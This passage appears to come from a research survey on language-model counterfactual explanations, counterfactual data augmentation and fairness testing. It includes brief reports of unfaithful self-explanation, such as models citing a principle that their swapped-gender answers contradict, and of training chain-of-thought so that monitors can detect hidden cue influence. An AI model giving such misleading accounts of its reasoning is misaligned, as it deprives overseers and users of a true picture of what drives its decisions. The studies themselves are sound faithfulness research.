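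The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the models were asked only for a counterfactual, nearly all of their edits were valid, but the edits were far too large. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three tables, with average excess distances of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This edit is valid because o3 would classify the new house as expensive, but it explains almost nothing about why o3 classified the original one as cheap. Across all models and tables, only 2.89% of the edits were the smallest possible.

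The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would work and told the models how they would measure its size. Average validity on the income table fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. For o3 it fell to around 40%, although its valid edits now had excess distances of only 0.01 to 0.02. These distances make the model look better than it is, because the score leaves out invalid edits. A model that only makes very small changes will succeed only when the original is already close to the boundary, where its edit will look almost perfect. The share of smallest possible edits rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

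Both failures could do harm. In an example from the paper, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and generates an explanation that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If 130 would have been enough, the explanation gives him a needlessly hard target. If even 110 would not have changed the prediction, he could reach the target and still be rated high risk.

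### Why the models fail

An unstable decision boundary can explain at most a small share of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income table. If the model's predictions changed with small differences in wording, an edit could be valid for one version of the prompt and invalid for another. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 50 versions of the income prompt. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the model's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

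Trouble with the distance formula may also have held back the models without extended reasoning, which correctly chose the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time. But o3 scored 100% on this test and still failed the main task.

The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning traces in which the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worked out its edits. The model compared distances correctly but treated the classifier as a separate system it couldn't examine, and never predicted what its own answer would be. A six-step plan that told it to do so raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34% and made the valid edits slightly larger. This is unsurprising, because pretraining rewards predicting other people's text and later training rewards good answers, but neither normally rewards a model for knowing what it would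 answer in a different conversation.

The tables are much simpler than real text, which could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. With only two to four features, the search should be easier than it is for a review. But numbers also let a model make a change that is slightly too small, such as adding one year to someone's age, whereas the word "dull" in a review has no obvious replacement that would only just change the decision.

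*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six datasets and found that results depended heavily on the task. On maths problems, validity was mostly in single digits, probably because a maths problem has many possible answers and reaching a chosen one takes a correct calculation, whereas a review only has to switch between positive and negative. Results also shifted when the model's earlier answer stayed in the conversation. Asking a chatbot "what would have changed your answer?" and then having it confirm the edit in the same chat is therefore not the same test as checking the edit in a fresh context.

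### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September 2026. They had ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models edit film reviews and inference pairs, and estimated that each doubling in model size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. The table gives the flip rates for their plain prompt in per cent.

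| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 22 |
| Llama 3B | 44 | 21 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 7B | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen 14B | 81 | 84 |
| Qwen 32B | 92 | 95 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 94 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the sizes of the models tested. The smallest model in the study with tables has 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement here happens below that size. When Qwen more than doubled in size, from 32 to 72 billion, it gained two points on reviews and lost one on inference. Llama gained 22 points on inference between 8 and 70 billion, but only about two on reviews. The 12-point figure is an average over a range that includes models too weak for the task, and extending it to models larger than these would be a mistake.

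The two studies also measure different things. The seven models already had a high flip rate on the tables before they were asked for small edits. Kalyvas and colleagues did ask for minimal changes, but their closeness score measures only how much of the original text remains. It can't show whether a smaller edit would have worked, and they don't claim that it does. Changing "dull" to "enjoyable" replaces one word but changes the sentiment a lot, so a review edit that looks small can still go further past the decision boundary than it needed to. I expect the flip rate would fall for reviews too if the prompt asked for one that is only just positive.

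The remaining question is whether the models edit the parts of a text that affect their decisions. Kalyvas and colleagues used datasets in which people had marked the words that justify the label, and calculated what share of each model's changes fell on those words. Larger models scored higher on this measure of human alignment, as did models that followed the prompt to list the influential words before editing.

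But that prompt did not reliably make the edits better explanations. With Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share of changes that fell on human-marked words rose from 43% to 60%, while the flip rate dropped from 92% to 82%. The edits looked more sensible to a person but were more often wrong about what would change the model's decision. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt lowers faithfulness, but their numbers only partly support this. Compared with the plain prompt, the prompt lowered the flip rate in nine of 20 comparisons and raised it in the other eleven, mostly with smaller models. For the three largest Qwen models, it lowered the rate on both tasks.

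Human alignment is also the wrong target when the model has made a mistake. In an example from the paper's prompts, the model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" entails "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field". It then changes "animal" to "cat" and answers no. The correct answer was no both times, so the pair would be useless for training, but it is quite a good explanation because it suggests that the model had treated the animal as a dog.

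### Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

A good explanation should help someone predict what a model will do next. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability and usually test it with explanations in ordinary prose. In these tests, the counterfactual is the test question, and the model doesn't have to write it.

The broadest recent test is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and explained their answers. Five language models, most of them also among the eighteen, then predicted what each model would answer in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases mostly came from real records and differed from the original in at most two features, so no generator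 could add changes of its own. The score is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of the 30 available points, so the NSG is 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The weakest models scored lowest, but scores showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models, which again suggests that scale helps less after a certain point. These models are newer than those in the other self-explanation tests above, though stronger ones have since replaced them.

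It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Depending on the family, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. So a different model that gave the same answer and a plausible reason for it could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder is evidence that models have some, but limited, knowledge of their own decisions.

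In 5% to 15% of the test cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong action and missed the apparent influence of gender.

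People may benefit less from a model's explanations than language models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that varied an earlier question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which is a small enough gain that it could be chance.

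The participants' comments help to explain the gap. They did well when the explanation contained a rule that applied directly to the new question. But some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger.

On average, strong language models that made the same kind of prediction gained 15 points, and weak ones gained about 31. Part of that gain may come from answering more often, since the models could also decide that they had too little information to answer. On the questions that people answered, the language model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time. Scores based on automatic predictors, including NSG, should therefore not be read as measures of human understanding.

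How useful explanations are also depends on the subject matter. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit et al., 2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's summaries, but there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

### Training models to explain themselves

Models may describe themselves badly because nothing in their training rewards them for doing it well. In 2026, several groups tried to fix this by adding such a reward.

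Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, inserted cues into questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and compared the model's answers with and without them. They then trained the model to write reasoning from which a second model could predict its answer without the cue. To allow this, the reasoning had to show whether the cue had influenced the answer. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, a monitor's score for detecting this influence rose by about 35 points. For more general counterfactual questions, such as the same question about a different substance, prediction improved by only two points. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one.

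*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, rewarding an explanation if it mentions an inserted word or phrase exactly when the insertion changed the model's decision. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take the credit, so a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

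For two models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Training on random words transferred only weakly to cues about a user's or teacher's opinion, with a correlation of 0.178 for one model and no comparable effect for the other. The paper reports the best figures, 0.664 and 0.607, as the results of this method on opinion cues, but it gives the same pair for a different method that only trains models to detect influence, so one pair may be a copying error.

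Cheah and colleagues point out another weakness. Before training began, they recorded which insertions changed the model's decision, but training can change those decisions, so the model may learn to describe its earlier behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares a trained model's explanations with its old and new behaviour. According to the paper's subtitle, the explanations tracked the change even though the training labels stayed fixed. This is encouraging because keeping the labels current requires running the model again during training, as Hase and Potts do before each round.

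These methods teach a model to report or predict the effect of a change that someone else has chosen, but not to find the smallest edit, which is where the models failed on the tables. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also trains models to predict such effects, acknowledges that the prediction isn't useful in itself, since one could simply run the model on the altered input. The same applies to an edit the model generates itself, because running the model, if it is available, takes little compute and is much more reliable than trusting its account. Prose explanations are harder to replace this way because they can name a cause that the user would not have thought to test.

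### Fairness tests

A fairness test changes a reference to a group, such as a religion, but unlike the usual counterfactual edit, it should leave the true label the same. If a classifier's score changes anyway, the classifier may be treating the group differently. The test works only if nothing else in the text has changed, so a generator's extra edits are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary explanation.

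In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. They took 200 online comments that referred to Islam and had been rated non-toxic by people. They then gave each one to LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, with the instruction "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment, and an automatic filter chose the best. For comparison, they also produced versions by deleting listed words (ablation), replacing those words with Christian equivalents (substitution) and using Polyjuice.

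Three of the researchers rated the results on four axes:

- Fluency and consistency: does the text read as natural language, without contradicting itself?
- Group reference: does it still refer to the group, explicitly or implicitly?
- Label: should it have the same label as the original, here non-toxic?
- Meaning: how similar is it to the original in meaning and format, from 0 to 4?

An edit counted as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, kept its label and scored at least 2 for meaning. The table shows the percentage of good edits.

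| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Same label | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
| Substitution | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| LaMDA | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 |

LaMDA wrote fluently, but 29% of its edits still referred to Islam after the filter. Its overall success rate was lower on comments about other groups, at 36% for transgender people and about 50% for Jewish people and for gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Substitution has the best scores in the table, but it can fail when it swaps in the name of a majority group. People rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless the subject is transgender athletes, so the edited comment still refers to the group it was meant to leave out.

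An invented example shows how bad edits distort the test. Suppose a classifier gives "That Muslim politician's plan is ridiculous" a toxicity score of 0.50, and deleting "Muslim" lowers it to 0.40. The group reference adds 0.10 to the score. If the generator also softens "ridiculous" to "unusual" and the score falls to 0.20, the classifier appears three times as biased as it is. If the generator writes "idiotic" instead and the score returns to 0.50, the test shows no bias. An edit that leaves in a reference to the group can also hide bias, because the classifier still reacts to that reference. Fryer and colleagues therefore measured toxicity only on edits their raters had accepted.

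A counterfactual can meet the accepted standard and still contain extra changes. In the paper's opening example, LaMDA rewrote a comment about headscarves, changing them to yarmulkes and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". The result is fluent, is no longer about Muslims and keeps its label. But it changes gender as well as religion, so a difference in toxicity could come from either. None of the four axes covers whether a second group reference has changed, and a rater checking for references to Islam could easily miss it.

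Among the good edits, ablation lowered the toxicity score by an average of 0.17, LaMDA by 0.15 and substitution by 0.08. But these averages come from different sets of comments. Only about 66 ablations were good, compared with about 169 substitutions, and the comments that ablation edits well tend to be simple. So the gap between methods may partly reflect which comments each one could edit well.

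The researchers suggest another reason for the smaller drop with substitution: the classifier may associate toxicity with any mention of religion. If so, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would leave most of the effect in place and make the classifier seem fairly even-handed. In a smaller comparison across groups, good substitutions lowered the score by only 0.05 for comments about Islam and 0.04 for those about Judaism, while LaMDA's more varied edits lowered it by 0.15 and 0.11. The substitution figures are based on just 16 and 10 examples, so the hypothesis is worth testing on more comments.

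## What happens when generated counterfactuals become training data?

A classifier learns any pattern that separates the labels in its training texts, including accidental ones. If most of the horror films in a collection of reviews got bad ratings, a classifier trained on those reviews will treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and may misjudge praise for a good horror film. Counterfactual data augmentation should correct this. If an editor changes "a dull horror film" to "a gripping horror film" and labels the result positive, "horror" appears once under each label, so only "dull" and "gripping" predict the label. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* describes this as repairing the model.

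The first support for training on counterfactuals came from human edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, a classifier that was given only the hypothesis of each inference pair scored 69% on the standard test set, presumably because it had learned the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. When the training data also included edited pairs, the score fell to 44%. The lower score is better, because the label is supposed to depend on both sentences in the pair.

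Classifiers that received both sentences also improved, at least on edited text. One trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edits, scored 67.1% on new edited pairs. A classifier trained on 8,300 unedited pairs scored 55.4%, and one trained on 500,000 unedited pairs scored 64.3%. On ordinary pairs, however, the classifier trained with edits did worst of the three. The edited test pairs also came from the same project as the edited training pairs, so this result doesn't show how the classifier would handle out-of-domain data, which come from a different source than the training data.

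### Edits that hide good evidence

Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that training on human-edited counterfactuals did not improve natural language inference on out-of-domain data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation that applies even when every edit is correct.

In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the pair a contradiction. Every other word of the hypothesis, including "two", now appears under both labels. This teaches the classifier to ignore the number, even though "three children" would also contradict the premise.

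The arithmetic is simple. Let the two labels be +1 and −1, and let a feature of the original text have the value m. If the editor leaves that feature alone and the label changes from +1 to −1, the pair's contribution to the correlation between feature and label is

m × (+1) + m × (−1) = 0

The sum is zero whether the feature is linked to the label by accident, like "horror", or is a good reason for the label, like the number of children. Only the features that editors change keep their connection with the label. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, editing only a small part of the useful features can make the model perform worse than no edits would.

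They found the same effect in real data. They sorted human edits of inference pairs by type, trained the classifier RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 75% to 79%, but lowered it on word replacements from 75% to 68% and on negations from 69% to 55%. Including more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on out-of-domain data.

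More edits of the usual kind did not have the same benefit. Human edits beat ordinary examples on out-of-domain inference only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Replacing ordinary pairs with edited data left BERT's out-of-domain accuracy at about 60%, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger classifier, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Edits can also create new accidental patterns in the data. People often add "not" to produce a contradiction, and hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. Joshi and He tested classifiers on hypotheses that ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". Those trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for those trained on ordinary data.

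People wrote all these edits, and a generator's edits may be even less varied. Wang and colleagues found in their six-language study that instruction-tuned models also fall back on "not". Some methods narrow the edits by design. Treviso and colleagues had CREST write only entailments and contradictions, because the neutral label is subtle. *SALAD* (2025), which trains a classifier to tell originals from counterfactuals written by a language model, also leaves out neutral pairs. Such edits can't teach a classifier the boundary between neutral and the other two labels.

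### Sexism and hate speech

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of human and generated edits for a socially sensitive task. The team trained classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech. Platforms use such classifiers for moderation, and social scientists use them to measure abuse. The human edits came from two earlier projects, one with trained crowd workers and one with experts.

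Sen and colleagues edited the same originals with Polyjuice, ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. They discarded empty outputs, exact copies and the refusals they could detect. They gave every remaining edit the opposite label to its original without checking whether that label was correct, as a fully automatic pipeline would. This is a severe test for Polyjuice, which receives no target label.

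Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where the human editors had only turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones. All the training sets for a task were the same size. Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times on each set and tested it on three out-of-domain collections for sexism and four for hate speech. They also tested it on HateCheck, a suite of deliberately difficult cases.

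Training on human edits lowered accuracy on data from the original source but raised it on nearly all out-of-domain datasets. For hate speech, human edits were the best training data overall. ChatGPT's edits also helped, though less, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results. For sexism, a mixture of human and generated edits worked best.

The difference came mainly from wrong labels. Two authors labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task without looking at the originals, then settled their disagreements. Across the three generators, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits had failed to change the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%. Since each generator contributed a third of the sample, the other two together must have failed in about 79% and 84% of cases.

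In one failure, Flan-T5 edited the sentence "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which was labelled sexist in the data. It changed "more" to "less", and the pipeline labelled the result non-sexist, even though the new sentence still generalises about the sexes.

Such a pair harms training in two ways. The generalisation that makes both sentences sexist appears under both labels, so it cancels out, like the two children near the lady. The only difference left is between "more" and "less", which has nothing to do with sexism.

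Sen and colleagues conclude that the generators changed either too little or too much, but their figures don't fully support this. On sexism, people changed an average of 2.4 tokens per text and Flan-T5 changed 2.6. The human edits succeeded because people chose the right words, which no measure of closeness to the original text would have shown. ChatGPT changed 11.6 tokens on average and mostly got the label right.

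Hate speech was harder for ChatGPT partly because half the time it had to make a harmless text hateful. It often refused, though sometimes it complied with the same prompt. Some refusals got past the filter and entered the training data under the label "hate", including one that contains the sentence "It is important to promote respect and kindness in all communications." The paper doesn't split the 42% between harmless-to-hateful and hateful-to-harmless rewrites, so it is unclear how much of it is due to refusals.

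### When a group's name becomes the cue

A correctly labelled edit can still teach a classifier the wrong pattern. In an invented example, "Women drivers are a menace" is labelled sexist and "Reckless drivers are a menace" is labelled non-sexist. Both labels are right, and the edit changes only one word. But only the sexist text mentions women, so the classifier learns that "women" is a sign of sexism. It may then flag "Women drivers won both races" as sexist.

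Edits in the other direction have the same effect when they make an ordinary insult hateful by adding a group's name. In a moderation system, this harms the people the system should protect, because members of a group are likely to mention the group when they write about their own lives.

Sen and colleagues found signs of this pattern in their training texts. Both people and ChatGPT often removed gender words to make a sexist text acceptable. For hate speech, the researchers estimated how much each edit's wording helped a trained classifier predict its label. Hateful edits that added an identity word were easier to learn, probably because the word had become a cue. The researchers infer that effective edits, including human ones, could increase false alarms on posts about marginalised groups. The inference is plausible, but measuring the harm would require counting how often the finished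 classifier flags harmless posts about each group.

An editor can avoid the problem by keeping the group's name and changing what the text says about it. ChatGPT did this when it changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to a statement of no preference between female and male teachers. "Female" then appears under both labels, so the classifier has to learn from the attitude instead of the word.

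Average test accuracy can hide this kind of error, so researchers also need test pairs in which the label should stay the same. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found 1,446 such pairs in HateCheck, and 600 in which the label changes. The study tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers and concluded that they do not measure hate the same way across groups. These models had no special training on counterfactuals, so augmentation is only one possible source of the problem.

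### CREST's edits did about as well as human ones

The results for film reviews are much more favourable to generated text. Treviso and colleagues trained a classifier on about 22,500 reviews, then added either human edits or CREST's. The table shows its accuracy on four out-of-domain collections, with the standard deviation over five runs. The percentages in the first column give the number of edits relative to original reviews. "Filtered" edits are those that CREST's own classifier gave the intended label.

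| Training data | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 76.5 ± 1.6 | 79.8 ± 1.6 | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.5 ± 0.7 |
| With human edits (8%) | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 80.7 ± 1.3 | 86.3 ± 1.0 | 89.1 ± 1.2 |
| With all CREST edits (100%) | 76.7 ± 1.0 | 80.6 ± 0.6 | 86.4 ± 0.6 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| With filtered CREST edits (85%) | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 79.3 ± 0.3 | 85.2 ± 0.9 | 88.0 ± 1.0 |
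| With filtered CREST edits (8%) | 76.6 ± 2.2 | 80.2 ± 1.7 | 86.1 ± 0.9 | 88.2 ± 1.0 |
| With filtered CREST edits (4%) | 77.7 ± 0.8 | 80.8 ± 0.7 | 87.0 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 0.6 |

The full set of CREST edits matched the human edits to within 0.1 points on every collection, but it was about twelve times as large. When the number of edits was equal, at 8%, the human edits did as well or better on all four collections. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs, and so are most of the gains over using no edits. The best results came from filtered edits at 4%, but doubling that amount removed most of the gain, so luck may have played a part.

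Filtering did not reliably help. Discarding the 15% of edits that CREST's classifier classified as invalid lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the four collections. A classifier tends to reject texts that are hard to classify, so the filter may have removed some correctly labelled edits that were more useful for training. The hate-speech results fit this explanation, since ChatGPT's edits were easier to learn than human edits but less useful out of domain.

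On inference, the edits hardly helped. Accuracy on MultiNLI, an out-of-domain collection, stayed between 64% and 67% whether the training data included human edits, CREST's edits or none, much as Huang and colleagues had found. Edits did add one or two points on a subset of difficult pairs from the original source, chosen because the hypothesis alone doesn't reveal the answer. The method was originally meant to weaken the accidental cue that the hypothesis gives to the answer.

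Ordinary augmentation also ignores the link between an original and its edit. Treviso and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which penalises the classifier unless it bases its prediction for the original on the words that CREST hid and its prediction for the edit on the words that CREST inserted. This gave slightly better results than ordinary augmentation on all four out-of-domain review collections. On human-edited inference pairs, however, it reduced accuracy from 71% to 67%, a drop much larger than the variation between runs. The classifier may have learned to focus on the kinds of words CREST changes and so missed other words that people change.

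### Why wrong labels hurt some tasks more

CREST's film-review edits were far from perfect. A separate classifier rejected about a quarter of them before filtering, yet using them all did no visible harm. The training procedure is one reason. The classifier's total loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was

L = L(originals) + 0.01 × L(edits)

A mistake on the edits therefore counted only a hundredth as much as a mistake on the originals. Treviso and colleagues tried several weights up to 1 and chose 0.01 because it worked best on validation data from the original source. At that weight, neither wrong labels nor good edits can affect the results much, so the near-tie between human and generated edits is weak evidence that the texts are equally good.

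Sen and colleagues mixed edits directly with originals, so the share of wrong labels mattered more. Edits were a quarter of the sexism training data, and 14% of ChatGPT's edits were mislabeled, so mislabeled edits made up 3.5% of the training set. For hate speech, edits were half of the data and 42% of ChatGPT's were mislabeled, which made up 21% of the training set. This sixfold difference may be why ChatGPT's edits fell further behind the human ones on hate speech.

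Film reviews also differ from hateful posts as texts. A review usually expresses an opinion several times, so a classifier that learns something false about one expression can still rely on the others. A short post may be hateful because of a single word or because of who is speaking, and its tone may be ambiguous. *PromptAug* (2025) used a language model to write extra training examples of conflict between people, then examined the wrongly labelled ones. The main themes in these examples were fluid language, ambiguous humour, ambiguous content and misinterpreted content. Few of these problems arise with a blunt verdict in a film review, such as "pure trash".

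Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but a generator repeats its mistakes. If it often swaps one gender word for another and leaves the sexism in place, every such edit trains the classifier on the same error. If the errors concern one group, they may make the classifier much worse for that group while barely affecting its average accuracy.

### Do newer generators fix the problem?

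The evidence from newer models is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual BERT on texts in six languages and added counterfactual edits by Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B or Llama3.3-70B. On natural language inference, English accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points but Swahili fell by 1 to 4. On topic classification, English rose by 1 to 4 points and Swahili fell by 2 to 8. The topic scores move in steps of one point, as they would on a test of 99 sentences, so an eight-point drop amounts to only about eight sentences, but Swahili fell in all six comparisons.

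Llama3.3-70B's edits changed the classifier's prediction for 91% of the Swahili topic sentences, yet training on them lowered Swahili accuracy by 5 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the edits often changed the prediction but not the true topic, so their labels were wrong. Removing unchanged copies and edits in the wrong language improved the results overall.

Language models can also write new training texts from scratch. *PersonaHate* (2026) used eight models to write hate speech about 34 identity groups from the viewpoint of 2,285 invented personas, and reports that the texts are effective training data when tested on four outside benchmarks. Refusals seem to be less of an obstacle than they were for ChatGPT in 2023. But these texts are not edits of existing ones, so the study doesn't test whether a model can change a text's label by changing a few words.

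Better models may not be enough. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), a benchmark of general augmentation methods, replaced Llama-3.1-8B with a stronger model from another family. The results hardly changed, and a method that retrieves existing examples stayed ahead. Stronger models should write fewer counterfactuals that keep the old label, but the problem Joshi and He describe would remain, because it comes from the narrow range of the edits and can occur even when every label is right.

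### Gender-swapped training text

Some augmentation changes a person's gender and keeps the label. If a collection of biographies contains "She is a nurse", adding "He is a nurse" should stop a classifier from linking the job to women. The simplest method swaps words from a list, which can produce nonsense. In an example from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (Tokpo and Calders, 2023), swapping turns "her Bachelor and Masters" into "his Spinster and Mistresses".

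In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) try to prevent such errors with little human work. A user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". The system finds other gendered words in a large collection of text, works out a counterpart for each and substitutes it. A language model then detects words that seem out of place in the new sentence, and another model replaces them. Tokpo and Calders use the resulting sentence pairs to train a generator that can rewrite new text.

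Training classifiers on FairFlow's output reduced their bias. One classifier sorted biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, using training data that the researchers had deliberately unbalanced. The gap between men and women in the share of positive cases it identified fell from 13.3 percentage points to 5.7 with FairFlow and to 5.5 with plain word swapping. In a test on toxic comments, the gap fell from 12 points to 4 with FairFlow and to 1 with word swapping, although FairFlow's text had much better perplexity. A variant that combined the error correction with a hand-made word list had the smallest gaps in both tests, at 4.4 and 0.5 points.

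Tokpo and Calders evaluate the text itself with two automatic scores, perplexity under GPT-2 and the share of texts that a BERT classifier assigns to the new gender. The second score is unreliable on some of the data, because the classifier counts 16% of the *unedited* comments and 36% of the unedited court cases as successfully changed. In the 2023 system, a BERT gender classifier also filtered the training text, so the filter and the scoring classifier may make the same mistakes, as they may with CREST.

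Neither score measures whether an edit changed something other than gender. For example, if "nurse" seems out of place after "he", the error-correction step might replace it with "doctor". The sentence would be fluent and clearly male, so it would do well on both scores, but the edit would have restored the stereotype it was meant to weaken. FairFlow's smaller fairness gaps suggest that this doesn't happen constantly, but someone would have to read the pairs to find out how often it does.

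The scores don't measure factual accuracy either. When asked to change the religion in a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism in 1579, FairFlow writes that he converted to Sunni Islam. Tokpo and Calders warn against using such text where facts matter, and add that the method doesn't guarantee fairness.

A later method has a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, found that training BERT on plain gender swaps made it worse at language in general. Its score for preferring meaningful sentences to meaningless ones fell from 79.9 to 68.4. When Llama 3 8B rewrote the swapped sentences with more context, the score fell only to 78.7. Stereotyping fell slightly with both methods. BERT preferred the stereotyped version in 60.0%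 of cases before this training, 58.6% after plain swaps and 57.8% after the rewritten ones, where 50% would mean no preference.

Parihar and colleagues also discard the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller model. They acknowledge that this may remove valuable complex examples, and they suggest adding fact-checking and human validation. A model may also be uncertain about a sentence because it describes a man or a woman in an unfamiliar role, and such sentences are the most useful training data for a model with gender stereotypes.

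## What should human evaluators check?

A person who reads an original text beside its edited version can spot most of the failures described so far, but researchers seldom ask anyone to do this. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite a 2021 survey of 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations for text and other data. Of these methods, 21% had user tests, and only 7% had a test that compared one method with another.

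A newer count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), covers explainable AI of every kind. Of the 18,254 papers it found, 128 (0.7%) tested a method with people. The field is much wider, and the search could find a human study only if the title or abstract mentioned one in certain words, so the result doesn't mean that testing has become thirty times rarer. But even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

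Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. In others, participants only answered "Is this explainable, yes or no?" or compared the new method with an alternative that had obvious faults, such as grammatical errors. A useful evaluation needs questions that can expose particular failures.

### Four checks for every text

The table lists four checks in the order raters should do them. For natural language inference, "the edited text" means the whole edited pair.

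| Check | What raters see | Failures it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | The edited text only | Edits that keep the old label, fit several labels or make no sense |
| Rate naturalness | The edited text only | Bad grammar, incoherence and abrupt changes of style |
| List the changes | The original and the edit | Needless changes of fact, person, tone or group, and leftovers from the old version |
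| Mark harmful or false content | The original and the edit | Stereotypes, false claims and contradictions |

Raters choose the label first because knowing the purpose of an edit could sway them. A rater who knows that a review was meant to become positive may look for praise in it. The doctoral students who rated CREST's edits saw each original and its label beforehand, so they could work out the edit's intended label.

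It is safer to leave the name of the experimental condition and the result of any automatic filter out of the rating form than to ask raters to ignore them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, one rater's form omitted both.

The evaluation form should offer every label in the task, plus "several fit" and "none fits". Participants in the *Truth or Twist?* study by Wang and colleagues had to choose the best label and could add, in an optional question, that several applied. If the required question included "none fits", the story about the pitcher who struck out "14 deals" could be counted as nonsense instead of a success or a failure.

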